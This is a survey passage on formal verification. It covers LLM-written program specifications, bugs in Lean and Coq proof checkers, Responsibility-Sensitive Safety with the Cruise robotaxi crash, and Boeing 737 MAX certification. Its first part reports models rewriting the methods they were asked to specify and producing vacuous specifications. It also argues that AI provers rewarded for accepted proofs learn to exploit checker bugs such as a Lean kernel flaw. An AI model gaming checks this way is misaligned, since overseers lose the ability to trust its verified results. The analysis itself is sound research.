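In *Spec-Harness* (2026), Misu, Lopes and colleagues ran these tests on specifications for Java methods. They began with 14,936 specifications that the verifier OpenJML had accepted. Six language models wrote 14,187 of them, using prompts from three earlier projects. Two older tools produced the rest: Houdini, which fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, and Daikon, which looks for patterns in a program's runs.

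| Method | Accepted specifications | No postcondition | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 556 | 16.7% | None |
| Daikon | 193 | 21.2% | None |
| SpecGen prompts | 4,552 | 33.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoSpec prompts | 4,476 | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| FormalBench prompts | 5,159 | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| All | 14,936 | 22.7% | 5.6% |

In 1,888 of the cases without a postcondition, the model returned the program with no specification, so the verifier had nothing to check. "Altered code" means the model changed the program it was supposed to specify. In 657 cases it rewrote part of the method, so the proof was about a different method.

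To score the specifications, Misu and colleagues replaced each method's body with a fixed input and output and had the verifier try to prove either that the specification accepted the pair or that it rejected it. They counted a result only if one of the two proofs succeeded. They tested preconditions as well as postconditions because one can need tightening while the other needs loosening. For example, one model's specification for a method that swaps upper and lower case had a postcondition that was too weak. It only required a lowercase letter to become some uppercase letter, so "b" could become "Q". The precondition was too strict because it excluded characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly.

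Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications allowed at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Another 18.9% allowed every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

These totals combine very different approaches. Of the accepted specifications from the FormalBench prompts, 64% met the three-quarters standard on one set of Java methods and 42% on a harder set. The shares were 44% and 29% for SpecGen, and 41% and 25% for AutoSpec. Houdini had the most specifications accepted by the verifier, covering 94% of the methods in the easier set, but almost none met the standard. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so they passed vacuously.

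Some of the six models, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, were old by 2026, but newer models had trouble too. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, met the standard on 60% of the easier methods and 25% of a sample of the harder ones. When it could see its Spec-Harness scores while it worked, the shares rose to 75% and 41%, measured on tests it had not seen. Claude Code also improved, but its stronger specifications were harder to prove. On the harder sample, the share that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45%.

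The scores are approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications by hand, and the three-quarters standard matched their overall verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs.

### Specifications for wrong programs

Misu and colleagues assumed the Java methods were correct, but people often verify a program to find out whether it is. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, each with its description in English. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers, and the researchers didn't tell the models which were which.

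Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one. A model could write four kinds of specification for it:

- Correct: the result is in the list and no item is larger. Verification fails, as it should.
- Misled: the result is the last item. The model has copied the bug, and verification succeeds.
- Weak: the result is in the list. Verification succeeds.
- Wrong: the result is the smallest number in the list. Verification fails, but the failure doesn't point to the bug.

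Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 did little better than the others, at 26%, but it wrote another 303 specifications that were too complex for the automatic sorting to classify, and some of those may have been correct. The automatic classifications agreed only moderately with those of human readers. The models also ran with reasoning turned off, so the results probably understate what they could do.

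In the most worrying cases, verification succeeded for a wrong program. This happened 83 times with GPT-5.4-mini, 69 times with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 33 times with GPT-5.5. In 111 of those 185 cases the model had been misled. The same prompts also led to 277 successful verifications of correct programs, so 40% of all successful verifications were of programs with a bug. With GPT-5.5 alone the share was 21%. These shares would be lower in a collection with fewer wrong programs, but an assessor who knows only that a model's specification passed can't tell whether the program is correct.

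Models were also worse at judging whether a program met its requirement when they used formal specifications than when they reasoned in plain English. The HoarePrompt method has a model reason in English about what is true at each point in the program. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6% of the wrong ones. With a basic prompt for formal specifications, the same model got only about a quarter of the correct programs through the verifier. Most of the difference comes from failed proofs of correct programs. Rejecting a correct program is inconvenient but less dangerous than approving a bug.

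### Comparing a specification with its requirement

If a model sees both the requirement and the specification, the requirement may influence how it reads the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement.

In one test case, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The specification instead required the result to equal the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model described this as all the elements except the last one, and the second model noticed that the wrong element had been removed. Dafny had accepted all 182 faulty specifications in its part of the test, including this one.

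Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They scored each approach by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 80% and 84% in the four languages, and the two-step method scored between 88% and 93%. A single model given the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as the two-step method scored between 83% and 89%, so part of the gain came from better instructions. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the strongest judge did about as well alone as with the two-step method. All the statements were short, so the results may not carry over to specifications thousands of lines long.

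A more direct approach is to compare the specification with one that people already trust, but the trusted one can be wrong. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, found an example in CLEVER, a set of Lean problems. The task was to compute a triangle's area from its base and height. The reference specification has this form:

If the base is 0, then (the area is 0, and if the base is not 0, then 2 × area / base = height).

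Because a bracket is in the wrong place, the specification requires nothing when the base isn't 0, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification for the same task requires the correct area, 3.

Nair and colleagues also wrote a specification of their own whose precondition excluded every input the function had to handle. It still passed every test of its postcondition, so anyone scoring only postconditions would have rated it perfect. The testing software was unreliable too. Of 469 specifications it recorded as not passing, 357 had run into errors in the software itself.

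### Bugs in proof checkers

So far the proof checkers had worked correctly. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and did not refute the conjecture.

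Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described the cause of the bug in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define new types of data by listing the ways to build them, and a type can contain itself inside another type. For example, each node of a tree can hold a list of trees. For such definitions, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If the original had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the helper type omitted the parameter and the kernel never checked it. A prover could put a badly formed expression there and derive a contradiction, which makes it possible to prove any statement.

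Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter, so the proof had to use a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

Another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, had come to light only days before. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes the fix, released on 22 July. *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth among its kernel changes, including these two.

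Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be deceptive. It works on an exported copy of a proof, so it is safe from code that tampers with the running Lean program. Of the five bugs, only the Collatz bug and one other affected it, because they remained in the exported copy.

The older estimate for Coq, as Rocq was then called, is one critical bug a year on average. It appears in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) and in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024). An abstract from the SPLASH programming conference (2022) describes a critical bug as one that allows a proof of falsity, and puts the kernel at about 18,000 lines. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

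Monniaux and Boulmé show why a small mistake in a kernel matters so much. In Coq, a proof is a value whose type is the statement it proves. A function declared to return a value of any type could simply call itself with the same input. It would never return anything, but if the kernel accepted it, it would count as a proof of every statement. The kernel therefore requires a function that calls itself to do so on a smaller input each time, and several of Coq's critical bugs were in the code that enforces this rule.

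A false proof can also bypass the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a one-screen "proof" that uses a Lean function for extracting part of a text. For an impossibly large starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command accepts the result of compiled code as an axiom, so the proof could use the definition to show that the extracted text was empty and the compiled code to show that it wasn't. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included the extra one, so an assessor who checked it would have had a warning.

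### Independent checkers and provers that search

A second checker helps because a false proof then has to pass both. It helps most if different people wrote it from scratch. The checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its developers had copied the way Lean's kernel handles new types. Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, did not have the bug.

But nanoda had accepted the disproof too, because the version that checked it was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Somebody else had reported and fixed the nanoda bug the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. With both checkers up to date, the proof fails.

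Two bugs are unlikely to line up in this way by accident, but much more likely to when a prover searches for anything the checkers will accept. Suppose one flawed proof in a million triggers a bug. A mathematician who makes a thousand flawed attempts has about a 0.1% chance of ever triggering one. An AI system that makes ten million flawed attempts will do so about ten times, and if its training rewards accepted proofs, it will learn to do so more often.

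The danger that an AI system's proof exploits a bug or a false assumption is greatest when the claim is false. A true claim usually has a sound proof, and the system may find that first. If a program doesn't meet its specification, no sound proof exists, so any proof the checker accepts must exploit such a flaw. An assessor less capable than the system may also be unable to find the flaw by reading the proof.

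A model rewarded for verified code can also learn to write weaker specifications, because they are easier to satisfy. Amster and colleagues describe a training system called AlphaVerus that guards against this by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification, like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

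## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for automated driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules, with a proof that no collisions happen if every road user follows them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that belonged to Intel. A verified compiler runs on hardware that mostly behaves as its model predicts, but a car shares the road with people who may do anything physically possible, so most of the argument about RSS concerns its environment model.

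RSS began as an alternative to road testing. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought society would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that level of safety by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Nobody can prove that a car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, can't stop one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed instead to prove that the car never causes an accident. They wrote formal versions of five common-sense rules:

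- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

### The safe distance

When one car follows another, the rear car needs enough room to stop even if the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. The minimum safe distance is:

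d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car applies after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car applies.

The table shows this calculation for two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

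| Part of the formula | b_min = 6 m/s² | b_min = 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 31 m | 31 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 85 m | 128 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 56 m | 56 m |
| Safe distance d | 60 m | 103 m |

At this speed 60 metres is two seconds of driving, which matches a common rule of thumb.

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance between cars. A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and each must then make a proper response. If one car is behind the other, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a for ρ seconds, then must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe. Cars that are side by side must stop moving towards each other. A car that has stopped in a dangerous situation must not start driving.

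The proof is by induction over time. The distance is safe when the rear car sets off. If it later becomes unsafe, the gap at that moment is just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends either with a safe distance or with the rear car stopped, and a stopped car can't set off until the distance is safe, so the argument starts again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to several lanes, junctions and pedestrians by considering each pair of road users separately. No collisions happen if everyone responds properly, and whoever failed to do so is responsible for any collision that does happen.

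### Braking on real roads

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what the RSS formula needs on real roads. It identifies serious problems, even though Intel funded the work and employed Weast.

The rear car can't measure how hard the front car can brake. Few vehicles can brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. The rear car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Suppose the rear car in the example keeps a distance of 60 m because its designers assumed b_min = 6 m/s², but the road surface allows only 4 m/s². If the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s (66 km/h). The theorem is still true, but its assumption about b_min was false.

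Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula doesn't prevent. The original proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear car, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, both from 30 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less room to stop. But the rear car starts braking a second later and gains 7.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so they collide if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

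Using worst-case values everywhere would require impractically long following distances. In one paper's calculations for two cars at 25 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of 40.5 m if it can brake at 0.6 g or better and the front car brakes at no more than 1 g. On ice, where the rear car may manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m. The same paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or icy hills, with a proof for each. The car must then recognize which region it is in, because the proof doesn't apply if the car uses dry-road distances on ice it hasn't detected.

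Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already acknowledged that an accident is possible if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Setting b_max very high would cover almost every case, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as standing still. In the example it would need a gap of 116 m, which is too much for normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Regulation can settle who is at fault when a car brakes harder than b_max, but the cars can still collide.

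### Perception, hidden road users and blame

The formula also needs correct positions and speeds. Mobileye's answer is to use at least two independent sensing systems that can detect any object. If each made a dangerous mistake about once in 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that engineers could measure each system's rate with about 100,000 hours of driving, which is a practical amount. This calculation is valid only if the systems fail independently, but an object hidden from one sensor is often hidden from the others.

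RSS limits what a car must expect from road users it can't see. If the car had to assume that another vehicle might come from behind any building at any speed, it could never turn out of a side street. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to reasonable speeds, and that a child hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly move into its path. The second assumption removes that hazard from the model. Koopman and colleagues would instead vary the car's caution with the evidence, so that it slows sharply if a ball rolls into the street.

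RSS also assumes that the car ahead keeps its own safe distance. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s with the 60 m gap, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car needs 116 m to stop. RSS requires it to swerve too, if it can do so without causing another accident. If it can't, it hits the stationary vehicle without breaking a rule. The driver who swerved broke a rule but wasn't in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whom to blame.

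The theorem about a single car is therefore about blame, not harm. It is still useful, because unclear liability discourages companies from selling automated cars. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS replaces vague duties with mathematically checkable conditions, so a company can show that its car acted responsibly. But whether the car had the right of way makes no difference to how badly it hurts a pedestrian who steps out too late for it to stop.

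In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out a minimum set of assumptions that developers of safety models for automated driving must consider (IEEE, 2022). The assumptions concern the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, and developers can apply them to models other than RSS. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group asks whether a model should allow for road users jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for behaviour that experience makes foreseeable. IEEE has since added an amendment, 2846a-2025, and a guide to applying the standard, IEEE 3321-2024.

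### Machine-checked and goal-aware versions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof of the rule for following another car, in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The model compiles to Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can compare the code with a driving simulator and use any mismatch to correct the model.

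Each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of scenarios. Hasuo's group developed a logic called dFHL for deriving the rules systematically. A statement in dFHL means that if A is true when a manoeuvre α starts, then α finishes, B is true at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. If the B of one manoeuvre is the A of the next, the two proofs combine into a proof for the whole sequence. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the method to intersections.

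A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the original RSS rules, much as an empty list satisfies a weak sorting specification. Goal-aware RSS also requires the car to reach a goal. In its main example, a car changes lanes and stops at a chosen place on the shoulder while keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same example.

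Proving that a whole driving system follows any of these rules is hard because the system usually contains neural networks. Hasuo recommends a simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a switch. A complex controller normally drives. When an RSS condition is about to fail, the switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. Only the switch and the simple controller need proofs. In scenarios that no rule covers, the complex controller keeps driving without a proof of safety.

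Researchers still use RSS widely, though often in modified forms. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes a system that generates test scenarios in which the car under test fails to avoid a physically avoidable collision. The system replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits, because the original formulas are deliberately conservative. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send some of their computation elsewhere. Any resulting delay counts towards the response time ρ, and in the example at 30 m/s each extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the safe distance.

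Complaints that the distances are too long and that they are sometimes too short can both be right, because values that are cautious on a dry road can be dangerous on ice.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The table gives times relative to the moment the car hit her.

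| Time | Car's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 2.5 m/s | The pedestrian enters a crossing against the signal, ahead of the car, which is accelerating from a green light |
| −5.3 s | 6.0 m/s | She leaves the car's lane, then stops in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan is approaching |
| −2.9 s | 7.9 m/s | The Nissan hits her without braking |
| −2.0 s | 7.9 m/s | The car's software loses track of her |
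| −0.78 s | 8.2 m/s | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | 8.5 m/s | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | 8.3 m/s | The car hits her, and a front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | Up to 3.4 m/s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 6 m |

It doesn't matter for this purpose whether Cruise's software used RSS, since the rules can be compared with the record either way.

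The RSS rules are ambiguous about the car's approach to the crossing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if a pedestrian enters the road at a safe distance, cars must brake and let them pass, even if the cars have priority. But the formula requires braking only once the distance becomes unsafe. In this case, the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

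RSS has no rule that covers the collision in the next lane. It compares the car with each other road user separately, and neither a Nissan driving alongside nor a pedestrian standing in another lane would normally require the car to brake. The danger was that the Nissan was about to hit the pedestrian. The car's software had predicted paths for both that could end in a collision, but it didn't consider that possibility. RSS also assumes a maximum acceleration for pedestrians, 2 m/s² in one of Mobileye's examples, and a person hit by a car at 9.7 m/s exceeds any such limit.

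Whether the car was responsible once she was in its lane depends on the parameters. With sample values that Hasuo quotes (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s²), the safe distance from a stationary person at that speed is 12.3 m. She was 6.6 m away, so the car would not be responsible under the basic rules. With ρ = 0.2 s and b_min = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 6.3 m, and a car that responded properly would have stopped in time.

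The stricter fifth rule requires the car to avoid any accident it can. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but according to the technical report it commissioned, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. The software issued the braking command half a second later, in response to an obstacle it had not identified as a person.

RSS forbids a car that has stopped in a dangerous situation from starting to drive, and following this rule would have prevented the dragging. But according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over out of traffic. It had no record of a person under the car, although a camera showed her legs throughout, so an RSS check on the software's data would have found nothing wrong. The goal-aware proof about pulling over would not have helped either,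 because it concerns distances from other vehicles.

The technical report found no hardware or software failure, much as investigators in Warsaw found the A320 serviceable. In RSS terms, the main fault was the false environment assumption that the software's data included everyone near the car. The failure to anticipate the collision in the next lane came from a gap in the rules themselves.

Blame was also a poor guide to what Cruise needed to fix. The Nissan driver was responsible for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders were so determined to correct news reports about this that they left out other important facts, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise filed (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting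 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because of a fault that it estimated could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Mobileye's target is equivalent to one death in 30 billion miles. The figures count different things, but Cruise's estimate covers only one fault in one part of the software.

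The updated software would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends that a car wait for a remote operator before moving after a collision like this. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A stationary car can block traffic, and San Francisco had already criticized Cruise for that. But a rule against moving after a collision until a person has checked is easier to satisfy than the RSS rule, because the software only has to detect that it has hit something, which Cruise's software did.

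## Aviation software rules and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union's EASA, accepts its maker's evidence that it is safe. For software, that evidence has to link the hazards of flight to individual lines of code. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software reacted to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

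### From a hazard to a line of code

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and tilting it raises or lowers the nose. One hazard is that it tilts nose-down when it shouldn't. Under the standards that aircraft makers normally follow, work on this hazard goes through six steps, shown here with invented requirements:

1. Hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, how each could fail and what would happen. A stabilizer that tilts too far could put the aircraft into a dive.
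2. Severity class. They class each failure by its worst effect, which determines how rare it has to be.
3. System requirement: "No single sensor failure may tilt the stabilizer nose-down."
4. High-level software requirement: "Command a nose-down tilt only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5 degrees." (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.)
5. Low-level software requirement: "Subtract one reading from the other, and return 'false' if the result is above 5 or below −5."
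6. Code. A programmer writes the function.

Each step needs evidence. Reviewers compare each requirement with the one above it. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and run them on the compiled program. Engineers also record which requirement each test and piece of code came from, a practice called requirement traceability.

The software steps come under DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes it as ED-12C. Regulators accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also covers changes to software approved under older versions.

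Under DO-178C, engineers give software a level from A to E based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and levels closer to A have more objectives to meet. The standard sets no failure rate for software. Software doesn't wear out as a sensor does, and showing by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 114,000 years of running time.

| Severity class | Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | How much of the code tests must exercise |
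|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | Every condition must change a decision on its own |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement must run |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No requirement |
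| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

At level D, the evidence mainly covers the high-level requirements and the tests against them. Level C adds checks of the low-level requirements and the source code. At level A, someone other than the author must do the checks for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of 62 at level C.

To illustrate the last column, suppose a program tilts the stabilizer if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is high. Level C needs only one test, with all three conditions true, so that the tilt command runs. Level B needs a second test in which the program doesn't tilt the stabilizer. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. The program passes all four whether or not the angle-of-attack sensor is accurate.

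It isn't clear how much the extra objectives improve safety. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge aviation software's good safety record but write that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" means here.

### Where a proof can replace a test

RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, together with DO-178C. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), slides about the drafting group, gives reasons for the supplement, including avionics suppliers' investment and the acceptance of formal methods in other industries' standards. The group included members from Airbus, NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins.

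Under DO-333, a proof can replace many of the reviews and tests in steps 4 to 6. It can show that the high-level requirements don't contradict each other, or that the code meets the low-level requirements for every input. In return, the software's maker has three duties:

- Justify that the method is sound, in the same sense as a proof checker.
- State and justify every assumption, for example that both sensor readings lie between −90 and 90 degrees.
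- Show that the formal statement means the same as the requirement written in English.

Engineers must still run tests on the aircraft's real computer, because a proof depends on a model of the hardware. CompCert's proof, for example, covered a PowerPC instruction that didn't exist.

Removing tests also removes a useful check. If the tests cover every requirement but never reach some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so it gives no such warning. DO-333 therefore requires an argument with four parts: the proofs cover each requirement completely, the requirements define what the software does under every input condition, no output depends on an input it shouldn't, and the code contains nothing the requirements don't call for. The second part is a form of specification coverage and concerns only the inputs the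 software has.

Cofer and Miller, of Rockwell Collins, produced three case studies for NASA to show what such evidence looks like. All three concern a two-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual flight with the desired flight and computes steering commands. One uses theorem proving, another model checking, and the third abstract interpretation, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value a variable can take. If the range for a divisor excludes zero, the program can't divide by zero there. Cofer and Miller chose the example to be realistic but did not attempt a complete certification.

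A maker that relies on a tool's result instead of checking it by hand generally has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for the job. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, formal tools had rarely been qualified, so between 2014 and 2016 NASA paid Rockwell Collins to study whether qualifying them was feasible.

Airbus used proofs before DO-333 existed. For parts of the A380's most critical software, its engineers proved individual C functions correct with a tool called Caveat instead of testing each one. They also use tools that analyse the compiled program to find its maximum running time and stack use, neither of which the CompCert theorem covers. Because Airbus's functional proofs are about source code, the company must also deal with possible miscompilation, and a qualified CompCert could help with that.

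### Requirements with no parent

Some software requirements, called derived requirements, don't come from the system requirements. For example, a software engineer might add the requirement "average each reading over the last two seconds" because the sensor readings flicker, even though the system requirements don't mention averaging. The averaging could delay the detection of a faulty sensor, and a software engineer can't tell whether that delay is safe for the aircraft. DO-178C therefore requires the engineer to send derived requirements to the people doing the safety assessment.

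Traceability helps find this sort of problem. Tracing up from the code finds functions that nobody asked for, and tracing down from the requirements finds any that nobody implemented or tested. But tracing covers only what engineers have written down, so it does not show that every hazard has a requirement. If they overlooked a hazard in step 1, or classified it as too mild in step 2, every requirement below can still have a source, a test and a passing result.

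### MCAS and the four-second pilot

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in differently shaped housings, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS was also needed to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

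Boeing considered the hazard that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and put it in the "major" class for normal flight. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement and correct it straight away. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigators, lists four assumptions behind the class:

- Pilots readily recognize the movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
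- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by using the trim switches, which move the stabilizer back.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorized.

Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Guidance for test flights often allows pilots one second to recognize a fault and three seconds to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would tilt the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily handle.

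The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies supporting the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. The assumption dated from a time when crews constantly watched the autopilot. NASA research had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which fault is coming.

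Boeing's simulator tests couldn't expose the problem either. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the sensor failure that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots had to deal only with the stabilizer. A false angle-of-attack reading also triggers the stick shaker, a warning that rattles the control column, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

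### One sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. The "major" classification allowed this. Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stick-shaker warnings in the 737 fleet over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by angle-of-attack failures. That is about one per 10 million hours, a rate 100 times below the limit for major failures but 100 times above the limit for catastrophic ones. The FAA's fail-safe principle also rules out designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however rare that fault is.

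KNKT estimated a higher failure rate, one per million hours, from the roughly 500,000 hours the MAX fleet had flown. That estimate rests on a single failure, so the fleet-wide figure is probably better. Either rate satisfies the "major" limit, which would have allowed five such failures in 500,000 hours.

In less usual parts of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft may fly), Boeing classed the same failure as "hazardous", with a limit of 1 in 10 million. It estimated that the aircraft would be there only a thousandth of the time and multiplied the probability of failure by that fraction, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough for the sensor and computer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this wasn't standard industry practice, and that the figure of one in a thousand was meant for choosing flight tests.

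The class also determined how closely Boeing looked at the design. Boeing didn't have to do a fault tree, an analysis that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, for a failure classed as "major". KNKT concluded that more detailed analyses like this would have identified the dependence on one sensor.

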